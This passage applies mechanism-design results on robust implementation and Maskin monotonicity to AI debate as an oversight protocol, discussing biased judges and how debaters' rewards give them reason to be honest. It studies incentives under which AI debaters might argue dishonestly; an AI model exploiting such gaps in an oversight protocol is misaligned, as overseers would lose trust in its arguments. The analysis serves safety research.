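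One reply is to look for mechanisms that work under many kinds of reasoning, so that less depends on choosing the right model of people. Chen and colleagues claim this robustness for mechanisms in which players report simultaneously. Eccles and Wegner show in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* that two-stage games in which players move in turn still work when players are slightly unsure of each other's preferences, provided that all players know their own. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) require still less of players in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, where the mechanism leads to the intended outcome even if players merely shift towards choices that would have served them better in the past.

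That last result suits systems that learn by trial and error, but it applies only to rules that are *Maskin monotonic*. Such a rule must keep picking an outcome after any change that makes the outcome no less attractive to anyone compared with the alternatives. A rule that raises the price with the good's value violates this condition. Trading at 70 doesn't become less attractive to the buyer when the good turns out to be worth 260 instead of 100, so a Maskin monotonic rule would have to keep the price at 70. The result therefore doesn't cover the contracts in the arbitration experiments.

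Robustness to different kinds of reasoning is also more useful for dealing with debaters than with the judge. A robust protocol can allow for a debater who reasons badly about an opponent, but a resentful judge may reason perfectly well and still want the wrong side to win. Fehr and colleagues discuss a remedy for such motives, based on work by Bierbrauer and Netzer, in which neither party can retaliate because neither can affect the other's payoff. But the price rules that permit this can't motivate some important kinds of investment. The equivalent in debate would be a verdict that had no effect on the debaters' rewards, which would give them no reason to be honest. Hiding the debaters' identities is a compromise, because the verdict still sets their rewards but the judge doesn't know whom it will hurt.
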